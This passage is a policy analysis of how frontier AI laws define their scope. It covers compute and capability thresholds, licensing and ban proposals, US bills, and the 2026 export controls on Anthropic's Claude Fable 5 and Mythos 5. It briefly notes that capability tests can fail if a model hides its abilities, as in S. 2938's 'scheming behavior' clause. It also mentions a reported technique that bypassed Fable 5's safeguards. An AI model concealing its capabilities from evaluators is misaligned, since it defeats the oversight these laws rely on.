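A fixed trigger stays at the same number until somebody changes it, while a relative trigger, such as Kumar and Manning's factor-of-ten threshold, moves with the technology. If the largest run uses 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold is 5 × 10²⁵. If the largest run a year later uses 2 × 10²⁷, the threshold rises to 2 × 10²⁶. A new model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP would therefore have come under the rule in the first year but not in the second.

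A relative trigger keeps the number of covered models fairly steady, but a model that drops out is as dangerous as before. It makes most sense if the main purpose is to learn about new capabilities, and less sense if it is to stop a particular harm, such as help with a biological weapon. It also makes planning difficult, because a developer would need to know the size of its competitors' largest training runs, which they may keep secret.

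Maldonado and Sexton both prefer capability-based triggers, which can keep up as training methods change. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that experts still disagree about which capabilities are dangerous and how to measure them. They add that if finding a dangerous capability brings a developer under the law, the developer has a reason not to look. Having the government run the tests could reduce this problem, but the rule would then need some other criterion to decide whose models to test.

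The power to change a trigger differs a good deal between these laws and proposals.

| Law or proposal | Type of trigger | Who may change it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Fixed number, as a presumption about a relative test of capability | The European Commission, through a delegated act |
| California | Fixed | The legislature; the Department of Technology makes recommendations every year |
| New York | Fixed | The legislature; the new office can recommend changes every year from 2028 |
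| Illinois | Fixed | The legislature; the state's emergency management agency can recommend changes every year from 2029 |
| ARI | Fixed at first, capability-based later | The federal regulator, on a fixed cycle |
| Maldonado | Capability-based and regularly updated | The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, under a mandate from Congress |

The Commission can raise the EU's threshold through a delegated act, which changes details of a law under a power that the law gives the Commission. It therefore does not need a new statute when, for example, hardware becomes more efficient. California's Department of Technology can only advise, and in its yearly review it must consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will apply, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. All three considerations favour something like a FLOP threshold, although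 the department must also keep the definition aligned with the frontier.

New York's office can adopt rules to carry out the act and may add reporting requirements, but the statute sets the FLOP and revenue figures. The office therefore has more discretion over what covered companies must do than over which companies are covered. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* notes that American agencies can update a regulation faster than a legislature can amend a statute, but that a regulation is open to more kinds of legal challenge. Federal courts have also abandoned *Chevron* deference, the practice of deferring to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear statutes. An agency with explicit power to change one number can probably defend its rule more easily than one that has to stretch a vague definition of "frontier".

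The state laws already combine two of these types. The FLOP and revenue tests decide which developers must write a safety framework, and the framework must describe the capability thresholds the developer uses to identify catastrophic risks. Developers choose those thresholds themselves. ARI's blueprint would keep both steps but have the federal government set minimum standards for the frameworks and check the models against them.

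## Licences and bans for classes of training run

A company that crosses the thresholds in the American state laws has to publish documents and report accidents, but it doesn't need permission to start its next training run. A legislature could keep the same thresholds but require a licence for the run, or ban it. The law would still be at level three and apply to the same companies, but it would restrict them much more.

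*Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed plan for licensing frontier models, calls this kind of licensing "approval regulation". A firm can't sell a product, and in some cases can't develop it, until experiments have convinced a regulator that it is safe. The United States regulates medicines this way. In 1937 a company sold a liquid version of a common drug after checking its flavour, appearance and smell but not its toxicity, and more than 100 people died. The next year, Congress required by law that companies provide evidence of safety before a new drug went on sale.

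### Licensing a company, a run or a model

A bank receives a licence as a company and can then make loans without seeking approval for each one, whereas a drug manufacturer needs a separate approval for each new medicine. AI licensing could follow either pattern, and the choice mainly affects the number of decisions. Suppose six companies each carry out five large training runs a year. Licensing the companies would take six decisions, plus renewals, while licensing the runs would take 30 decisions every year. Both kinds of licence are at level three for who must apply and at level four for the decisions.

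A company licence suits the company-wide dangers that Ball and Ramakrishnan describe, such as poor security. It is weaker evidence about any particular model, and the public may assume it guarantees more than it does. Some financial firms have used their licensed status to promote harmful products that their regulator didn't oversee. A run licence suits a danger that depends on what one model turns out to be able to do.

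A developer that loses a company licence has to stop all its covered work, while a developer that is refused a single run has to stop only that project. A regulator may therefore hesitate to withdraw a company licence over one bad model.

A regulator could also license only the finished model. This is simpler, but it does nothing about theft, because a thief can copy a model as soon as it exists. *Certified Safe* therefore proposes approval before training and again before release, with separate certificates for the data centres.

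### From application to approval

*Certified Safe* takes most of its procedure from the way the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new aircraft designs. Under this procedure, an imaginary Federal AI Administration would make decisions at five stages.

| Stage | What the developer provides | What the regulator decides |
|---|---|---|
| Early planning | An estimate of the computing it will use | Whether the project needs approval |
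| Before training | An application to train | Whether training may start |
| During training | Test results from intermediate versions of the model | Whether to continue, demand more security or pause |
| Before release | Experiments and arguments that show the model is safe | Whether the developer may release the model, and to whom |
| After release | Incident reports and further tests | Whether to suspend or revoke the approval, or impose a fine |

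A developer would have to apply for a licence if it planned to use more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including fine-tuning. The regulator could also choose to review a slightly smaller run, or one with an unusual design. That discretion puts part of the trigger at level four.

A board of officials and independent experts would judge the application to train. The application would include the model's design and training data, a timetable for the computing, the planned safety measures, and evidence that the data centres could resist theft. The developer would also have to forecast the model's abilities at several points during training.

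Suppose the developer forecasts that the model will score 60% to 70% on a test of hacking skills halfway through training, and it scores 85%. The developer would have to revise its later forecasts, and the board could require stronger security. In an extreme case, such as a model matching the best existing ones after a third of its training, the board could order a pause. Developers would have some reason to forecast honestly, since forecasting too high would require needless security and forecasting too low would risk a delay.

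During training, the regulator and the developer would agree on the requirements for release. In aviation, such requirements can be specific. For example, an aircraft's emergency lights must work for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing, and the Airbus A380 had to meet 32 special conditions on top of the standard ones. Nobody has a comparable list for AI. *Certified Safe* doesn't draft one, and says the difficulty of writing a complete list is among the main obstacles to its plan.

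The developer would then carry out the agreed tests, and the regulator would repeat a sample of them with full access to the model. The regulator could keep its choice of tests secret to make cheating harder. A developer whose model failed could offer more evidence, change the model and repeat many of the tests, or ask for a narrower approval. For example, a model too biased for public release might still be acceptable for use by a few trained employees.

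The approval would specify how the developer could use the model, and any other use would be illegal. The regulator could respond to a breach by fining the developer or by suspending or revoking the approval. Secret use inside the company would be among the hardest breaches to discover, because there would be no product for outsiders to notice.

*Certified Safe* supports its choice of template by citing the FAA's record of only two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010, with more than ten million flights a year. That figure leaves out the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in Indonesia and Ethiopia, which killed 346 people on a type of aircraft the FAA had certified. Approval can fail even when experts understand the technology far better than they understand large AI models.

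The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell examined the case for this kind of regulation in *An FDA for AI?*, a 2024 paper that *Certified Safe* cites often. They point out that even if a regulator refuses no applications, companies will test more before they apply, because the regulator will probably demand more evidence than they would demand of themselves. But Carpenter and Ezell warn that the number of firms could become too large for the regulator to manage.

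### When a licence becomes a ban

A licence is a ban in practice if nobody can meet its conditions. This can happen even if each condition looks reasonable. Suppose a release licence has 30 requirements, and the test for each one correctly passes a compliant model 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that a fully compliant model passes every test is:

0.95³⁰ ≈ 21%

With tests that are right 99% of the time, it rises to 74%. Letting developers repeat failed tests would help too, but would also give unsafe models more chances to pass.

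Some licence conditions are impossible to meet because no one yet knows how to meet them. For example, a law might require proof that no user could ever trick a model into helping with a weapon, which no current test can provide. The requirement would act as a ban until researchers found a method. A legislature might intend this, or it might impose the ban by accident.

The effect of a licensing rule also depends on its deadline and on what happens if the agency misses it. The 1938 drug law gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) 60 days to block a new drug, and Congress extended this to 180 days in 1962. An agency with too few staff will license nearly everything if a missed deadline counts as approval, and stop nearly everything if it counts as refusal. An AI regulator could well be short of staff. *Certified Safe* reports that the Federal Aviation Administration's certification service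 employs more than 1,400 people, and that only about 5% of people with AI doctorates work in government.

### Licensing proposals in the United States

In 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the Senate that his company supported licences with risk assessments before release. Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, also asked for a licensing regime. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework under which developers would need risk management, testing before release, data governance and incident reporting to get a licence.

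Gillian Hadfield, Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed a milder instrument in July 2023, a national register of the most advanced models. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield 2026) explains that a developer would have to tell the government its model's size and data sources, the tests it had done and the risks it knew about. The information would be confidential, and the model wouldn't have to meet any standard. The threshold would start just above the largest existing model, because the purpose is to let the government see new models rather than to mark where danger begins.

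Commercial buyers would also face penalties for using an unregistered model, which gives the register more force than a reporting duty. If officials suspended a registration after discovering a serious danger, buyers would have to stop using the model. Their software might check the registration automatically each time it called the model. Registering a model is therefore easy, but suspending its registration would stop its use as effectively as revoking a licence. The duty to register is at level three, and the power to suspend is at level four.

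Hawley and Blumenthal introduced S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, in September 2025. It would require the Department of Energy to set up a testing programme within 90 days, and developers of systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to take part. On request, developers would have to hand over material such as the code, training data and model parameters. A developer that didn't comply couldn't release its system and would be fined at least $1 million a day. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, a year of the minimum fine would be about 1.8% of revenue.

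The bill requires developers to submit to testing and bans release if they refuse. It resembles a licensing law, but it sets no standard that a system must meet, so a developer could take part, receive an alarming report and release the system anyway. Chemical Facility Security News takes a similar view in its *Review* (2025), noting that the department would gain no formal power to regulate developers but calling the combination of required information and penalties a de facto regulatory scheme.

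The bill counts anyone who "substantially modifies" a covered system for commercial use as a developer, so a small company that adapted a large downloadable model could face the same daily fine as the model's creator. It also defines deployment as giving access to people outside the developer's custody. A company could use a dangerous model internally without breaking the ban on release, although it would still have to take part in the programme.

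The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Within 360 days, the department would have to recommend a permanent oversight system, including any licensing requirements, so the bill could lead to a real licence later. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* lists no action after the bill's referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced. A newer draft from the Office of Senator Blackburn has two sections with the same headings as the bill's main provisions.

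The 2026 proposals in Congress would mostly let officials stop a developer, rather than require every developer to obtain permission. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced one of them, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's development work if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", and that a new under secretary of commerce could license independent organisations to assess AI companies. Outside Congress, the Trump administration began informally reviewing models before release (Lau, Frame and Lennett, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

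A developer could therefore start any run it liked unless the secretary intervened. Under a licence, the developer has to show that its model is safe, while under the FRONTIER Act the government would have to show that the danger was imminent. The difference is large when the evidence is poor. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that the bill was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September and that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November.

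Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar discussed another version. Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a reposted Reuters article, says the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and could send government auditors to test their products. The negotiators were also considering giving federal courts a role when the government wanted to block a release. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) adds that the draft would override state AI laws. By September 29 the talks had stalled, and Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, thought it unclear whether the senators could introduce a bill before the November election.

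### Pauses, caps and superintelligence bans

A ban on a class of training run needs a definition of the class and, unless it is permanent, a way to end. The main proposals differ widely on both.

| Proposal | What it would forbid | What would end the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months, during which developers would agree on safety protocols |
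| Public statement, October 2025 | Developing superintelligence | Broad scientific consensus that it is safe, and strong public support |
| Sanders and Casar, September 2026 | Developing or deploying superintelligence | Nothing short of a new law |
| Anthony Aguirre, 2025 | Training above 10²⁷ FLOP, and running a system above 10²⁰ FLOP per second | A decision to change the caps |
| Draft treaty by MIRI researchers, 2025 | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP | A decision by the member countries to change the limit |

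The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technology, published the 2023 letter. It asked AI companies to voluntarily pause training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies didn't pause quickly. The companies kept training larger models. The letter didn't say how to measure "more powerful". If regulators had compared amounts of computing, the pause could have stopped a very large weather model. If they had compared abilities, a developer might not have known that its run was forbidden until the run was well under way.

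The institute's 2025 statement is narrower in what it forbids, because it describes superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Few harmless products would meet that description. It is harder to say when development starts, because the same training run might count if the company openly hopes to build superintelligence but not if its aims are more modest.

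The conditions for ending the ban resemble those of a licence, except that no single applicant can satisfy them. A company might prove that its own model was safe and still have to wait for scientists to agree and the public to approve. This makes sense if the danger would fall on everyone, but it also means a few determined sceptics could prolong the ban, depending on who decides what counts as a consensus.

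On September 3, 2026, Senator Sanders and Representative Casar announced their plan for a permanent ban. They had not yet introduced a bill when WLRN described the plan later that month. A summary defines superintelligence as a system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", or one capable enough to dominate humans. The ban's scope would depend on how many human abilities the final text requires a system to match. *Certified Safe* reports that Google's Gemini Ultra scored 90% on a broad multiple-choice exam, just above an estimated 89.8% for human experts, so a loose reading of the definition might have banned a model already on sale in 2024.

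S. 2938 defines superintelligence more tightly but doesn't ban it. A system must be able to work autonomously for long periods towards broad objectives, match or exceed humans across most domains, and potentially modify itself in ways that could escape human control, or be easy to modify so that it can do all three. A chess program would fail the test, and so would a model that knew more than any expert but couldn't act on its own. The modification clause covers developers who leave out one ability to avoid the law, but lawyers would dispute what "easily" means.

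The proposals with FLOP limits are clearer about what they cover. Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, would cap computing for both training and use. The draft treaty, from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would go much further. It would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and allow runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP only under monitoring. A rough calculation, using the earlier assumptions of 400 trillion useful operations a second per chip and $2 per chip-hour, shows who could reach each limit:

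| FLOP | Chip-hours | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 6,900 | $14,000 |
| 10²⁴ | 690,000 | $1.4 million |
| 10²⁶ | 69 million | $139 million |
| 10²⁷ | 690 million | $1.4 billion |

Both proposals are at level three, but they would restrict very different numbers of developers. Only a few companies can spend over a billion dollars on one run, while a great many companies and universities could spend $1.4 million, and a small research group could reach the treaty's monitoring tier. Epoch AI counted 33 models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, which is at least ten times the treaty's limit. These include models that people mostly use to write emails and computer code. The treaty would therefore stop many developers whose next model would have been harmless.

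The low limit is meant to delay dangerous models for longer, though, as training methods improve. *Certified Safe* cites an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could match a 10²⁶ FLOP model with 10²⁴ FLOP after 6.6 halvings, or roughly four and a half years. Better methods would eventually let developers train dangerous models under any fixed cap, which is why the MIRI draft would also restrict some AI research. The ban itself might slow this progress, since developers often find better methods by experimenting with large runs.

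### Compute, capability or training method

A ban could also apply to a training method, such as training models to pursue goals over long periods with little supervision. Machine learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio has suggested restrictions on AI that acts as an agent, but it is hard to write a clear rule that separates agents from ordinary products. Even a basic chatbot keeps track of what it has already written, and a customer-service system may take a dozen steps to arrange a refund.

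| Basis of the ban | When a developer can know it applies | A harmless case it might catch | A dangerous case it might miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Before training | A very large weather model | A dangerous model that needed less computing |
| Capability | During or after training | A well-controlled model that scores highly | A model that hides what it can do |
| Training method | Before training | A customer-service agent | A dangerous model trained in a new way |

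Compute is again the easiest basis for a rule on starting a run. A ban based on capabilities has to rely on forecasts made before training, and if a forecast is wrong, a company may end up with a model it was not allowed to train. The law would then need a rule on whether the company must delete the model.

Capability tests can also give the wrong result if a model hides what it can do. S. 2938 lists "scheming behavior" among the incidents to test for, and its definition includes a system that hides its true capabilities. More capable models might be better at hiding them, so a test could fail in the cases that matter most.

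A ban on a training method could be the most precise option if researchers knew which methods were dangerous. But it would apply only to training, and developers can add abilities afterwards. *Certified Safe* describes "scaffolding", ordinary software built around a model that improves its performance without changing the model itself. A company could train a model by a permitted method and then use scaffolding to turn it into an agent. To close this gap, lawmakers would also have to regulate the finished system, and those rules would cover many companies that have never trained a model.

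Like the state laws, the scheme in *Certified Safe* combines a compute threshold with capability tests, so any dangerous model below the threshold escapes both.

### Whether licences protect established companies

Opponents of licensing often argue that it protects the companies that already lead the industry. In one version of the argument, large companies lobby the regulator into writing rules that suit them. In another, they benefit even without lobbying. *Certified Safe* cites research by Carpenter which found that product approval can favour "larger, older producers", because a regulator that knows a company well may ask it for less evidence and decide faster.

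A fixed application cost adds proportionally more to the cost of a smaller training run. Suppose an application costs $20 million whatever the size of the run. This adds 14% to the cost of a $139 million run but only 1.4% to the cost of a $1.4 billion run. A six-month wait for an answer can also be harder on a start-up, which may have nothing else to sell, than on a large company that can keep selling its existing models.

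*Certified Safe* replies that few small companies would need a licence, because they can't afford runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. It argues that the problem is shallow and proposes using fees from large applicants to subsidise newcomers. The first point is strong today, because a company that can spend $139 million on computing is not small in the usual sense. Some newcomers also have plenty of money. xAI, for example, was already worth $24 billion in May 2024.

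The reply gets weaker as computing gets cheaper. If the performance that a dollar buys doubles every two years, as *Certified Safe* assumes, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP will cost about $35 million after four years, and a $20 million application would add 58% to that. *Certified Safe* also cites a 2024 forecast that the cost of training a model as capable as one trained with 10²⁶ FLOP would fall from more than $150 million to $1 million by 2028. The regulator would have to lower its threshold to keep covering such models, but many more small companies would then need a licence, and it would have to raise the threshold to keep its workload manageable. Licensing therefore spares small companies only if the regulator is willing to let some capable models go unlicensed.

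Subsidies can reduce the cost of an application, but not the delay or the regulator's familiarity with large companies. Fees from large applicants could also make the agency depend on the companies it regulates, a risk that *Certified Safe* acknowledges. Registration is a cheaper alternative for newcomers. Hadfield expects the disclosures need not be a major burden for developers of any size, although the government would learn less about each model.

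Bans can protect established companies more than licences do. A new cap of 10²⁴ FLOP on training would let companies keep selling models they had already trained with a hundred times as much compute, unless the law also restricted the use of those models. No competitor could legally train a model with that much compute. A licensing system would at least let newcomers apply for permission. The treaty's supporters could answer that preventing a catastrophe matters more than competition, but a government that agreed would still have to decide who could keep using the old models.

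Critics have also treated the industry's support for regulation as evidence of self-interest. Altman's support for licences in 2023 fits this suspicion, since OpenAI was then the best-known company that could expect to get one. In September 2026, after Altman and other industry leaders endorsed slower development, President Trump argued that strong regulation would instead bankrupt them, according to WLRN. Either outcome is possible, depending on the rules. A costly licence that large companies can obtain would help them against newcomers, while a ban on their next generation of models could destroy much of the companies' value.

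## Government orders against one company or one model

A licensing law defines a class of models and leaves officials to decide individual cases. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department acted without defining a class, sending Anthropic a letter that required licences for foreign access to two of its Claude models. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), this was the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

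### The voluntary testing framework

On June 2, ten days before the letter, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The order gave federal agencies 60 days to design a framework for testing advanced models (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). Developers could choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a model to other trusted partners. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a May draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14.

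The framework applies to "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified process for measuring their hacking abilities. A developer can ask whether its model is covered, but it can't check for itself as it could with a FLOP threshold.

Section 3 of the order states that nothing in that section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. However, section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. These include the Commerce Department's power over exports, so section 3 did not protect developers from export restrictions.

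### The letter of June 12

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12.

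Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the letter as a directive to suspend all access by foreign nationals, but the wording quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026) required Anthropic to apply for a licence before exporting or transferring the models to any destination or any "foreign person". Anthropic had no licence when the letter arrived, so the requirement immediately worked as a ban.

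The letter was an "is informed" notice, which the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can use to tell one company privately that it needs a licence for certain exports. Such notices take effect at once, without public rulemaking. Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that BIS had previously used them to block sales of advanced chips to China.

Reports differ on how much the government explained its reasons. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) quotes a concern about military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Bloomberg reported that Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions, and Anthropic complained that it had received no specific details. These accounts can all be accurate if Lutnick named the kind of risk that the regulations require but left out the facts behind it.

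An official told Axios that another company claimed to have bypassed the models' safeguards, and that the administration had asked Anthropic, without success, to pause the release (Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*). Anthropic later identified the source of the claim as a report by Amazon researchers. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, told a House committee that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). He confirmed that no interagency review had taken place and argued that the law didn't require one.

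Anthropic could have applied for a licence or gone to court, but it complied and negotiated instead. One of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued on June 23. Legion, which had employees in Canada, argued that the Commerce Department had exceeded its authority, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

The main legal question was whether using a model counts as exporting it. A customer who sends a prompt receives an answer but not the model's parameters. Mayer Brown points to three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the department already had that power.

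The department could reply that a foreign laboratory can use a model's answers to train a copy, so access gives away some of the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this reply would probably fail. Export rules let companies share the machine-readable form of a program with foreign nationals in the United States, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The government lifted the controls a week after Legion LegalTech sued, which gave the customer most of what it wanted without settling the question.

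### How a rule for foreigners affected everyone

The letter left Americans free to use both models. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it turned the models off for everyone. The company said Fable 5 had been deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

Even a good nationality check might not have been enough. If a service had 100 million foreign users and its check identified 99% of them, a million would still get through. Lutnick had threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for failing to comply, so Anthropic had a strong reason not to rely on such a check.

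The letter had a narrow target and a very wide effect, the reverse of the levy with 1,000 payers, which fell mainly on three companies. The letter still belongs at level five because only Anthropic had to comply, but a record of its level and count would not show how many people lost access.

The government may have wanted a complete shutdown. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials used export controls to block Fable 5 for Americans too, knowing that Anthropic could not comply otherwise. Some evidence supports this. According to Rozenshtein, David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the administration had first asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model. The official who spoke to Axios also thought the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, which a rule that left it available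 to every American would not have achieved.

### Restoring access

Mythos 5 returned first, after Lutnick dropped its licence requirement in a letter of June 26 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Fable 5 remained restricted, although it had the stronger safeguards. Its users were the general public, whereas the government could check the organisations using Mythos 5 one by one. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and to adjust the licence requirements if circumstances changed, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

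The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1, 19 days after the first letter. S&P Global calls this a partial reversal, but Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the controls on both models had ended. The accounts may differ because Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on which further partners would receive Mythos 5.

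Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the reported technique. It also made several commitments:

- to give the government early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards;
- to tell officials quickly about serious ways around those safeguards;
- to provide staff and computing power for joint research;
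- to help develop a common, voluntary security standard for the industry.

The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the department dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. The first commitment resembles what the June 2 order invited developers to offer voluntarily. However, Anthropic had already tested models with the government before the dispute, so this cooperation didn't begin with the letter.

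### GPT-5.6 and the argument over licensing

OpenAI had planned to make GPT-5.6 widely available on June 26. At the government's request, it first released the model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The company called this a short-term step, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news" when he announced it. The administration cleared a broad launch on July 8, according to an Axios report quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

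The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that these events amount to a licensing system. The government influenced when two leading developers could release their models and who could use them first. After the letter to Anthropic, other companies had reason to fear that refusing a request would lead to an order. Lutnick's wording supports this reading. When the controls ended, he wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

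Kessler's testimony also supports this. Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler answered that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the route in the June order.

But no law forbids the release of a frontier model without approval. A developer that refused to take part could release its model, and the government would then have to act against it, probably using the same doubtful theory of exports. Under a real licensing law, releasing the model without approval would itself be illegal. According to Axios, Sacks secured the order's disclaimer on licensing because he feared the largest laboratories would capture a licensing system.

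"De facto licensing" therefore describes the pressure on companies better than their legal duties. How well the phrase fits depends on whether developers believe the threat. OpenAI's decision suggests that it did, although it could also have agreed because it shared the government's concerns or wanted good relations with officials.

A statutory licence would normally have published conditions. The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but declined to publish it. The Center for American Progress warns that officials could secretly give early access to political allies, or delay one company's model while letting a competitor release its own. It does not say that either has happened, but outsiders would find such favouritism hard to detect.

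### The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon when the letter arrived. Under a $200 million contract, the company refused to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes. When Anthropic held to its limits, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally declared the company a supply chain risk on March 3, 2026, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). The Pentagon then ordered Anthropic's products removed from its systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in work for the department.

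The Pentagon relied on two statutes, and the courts reached different results. On August 27 a federal court in California set aside the designation under one of them, 10 U.S.C. § 3252. That statute concerns sabotage or subversion by an adversary, and the court did not think this covered a supplier enforcing contractual limits in good faith. The court also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

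On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The statute in that case, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product's design or operation. Judge Gregory Katsas held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulation, whatever Anthropic's motive. He also found that the company had received prompt notice, an explanation and a chance to contest the decision.

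Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had wanted to protect government systems from threats such as foreign sabotage, and that under the ruling contractors would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being labelled a security threat (MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*). Anthropic has challenged the ruling, but the exclusion was still in force in November 2026.

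The Pentagon could have pursued the same aim with a procurement rule that required every AI supplier to accept all lawful uses. That would have been at level three, and Anthropic could have lost its contract without being named. The exclusion and the other federal measures differ considerably in force and in who has to comply:

| Measure | Level | Legal force | Who has to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
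| June 2 testing framework | 3, with some decisions at 4 | None | Nobody, though developers may join |
| June 12 letter | 5 | Required permission | Anthropic |
| Request on GPT-5.6 | 5 | None | Nobody, though OpenAI agreed |
| Pentagon exclusion | 5 | Ban within defence work | The Pentagon and its contractors |

The last row shows that the company an order names isn't always the one that has to obey it. Any contractor that uses Claude in defence work could break the Pentagon's ban, while Anthropic can still sell to other customers.

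### Advantages and drawbacks of named orders

The clearest advantage of these orders is speed. Anthropic took both models offline within hours of receiving the letter. By comparison, New York's RAISE Act takes effect more than a year after the governor first signed it. If Fable 5 really had given the public a powerful hacking tool, even a few weeks of rulemaking could have been too slow.

An order against one company or model can also lead to a specific fix. Anthropic reports that its new classifier blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, although it also flags harmless coding requests more often. A general law couldn't easily have required that change.

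In principle, a named order should also affect few bystanders. The June letter affected many, mostly because it distinguished users by nationality. An order to fix one weakness by a deadline would have been just as targeted and could have left the models online. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions, and Rozenshtein warned that controls on Anthropic's foreign employees could exclude researchers needed to fix the problem. Customers could still use Anthropic's other models.

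The unpredictability of such orders is harder to avoid. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the company had tested Fable 5 with the government before release and received approval to deploy it. The letter came three days after the launch. On June 18, two Democratic and two Republican House members asked Lutnick which criteria he had used, what Anthropic would have to do to regain access, and whether his department had judged other models by the same standard (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Without answers, another developer couldn't tell whether its next release would face a similar order.

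Anthropic tested eight other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and found that all of them could reproduce the most serious demonstration in the Amazon report. If that ability was the danger the government was trying to prevent, the order covered one of the nine underlying models known to have it. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict the others.

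The figure comes from tests by the company that wanted the order lifted, and the government may have feared something worse. Anthropic says Mythos 5 can find and exploit software vulnerabilities more effectively than any other model. Fable 5 shares the same underlying model, so a more serious failure of its safeguards could have given the public abilities that GPT-5.5 didn't have. Singling out Anthropic's models would then have made sense. Anthropic maintains that the reported technique exposed no such abilities, while Sacks described it as making a cyber weapon operable. The public evidence favours Anthropic's account of the specific demonstration, but it can't show what officials knew from classified sources.

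Officials could issue named orders just as quickly and still explain them better. A proposal in War on the Rocks would require a written determination and independently validated findings, put the burden of proof on the government, and let an order lapse if officials missed their deadlines. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish technical criteria for the models that concern it.

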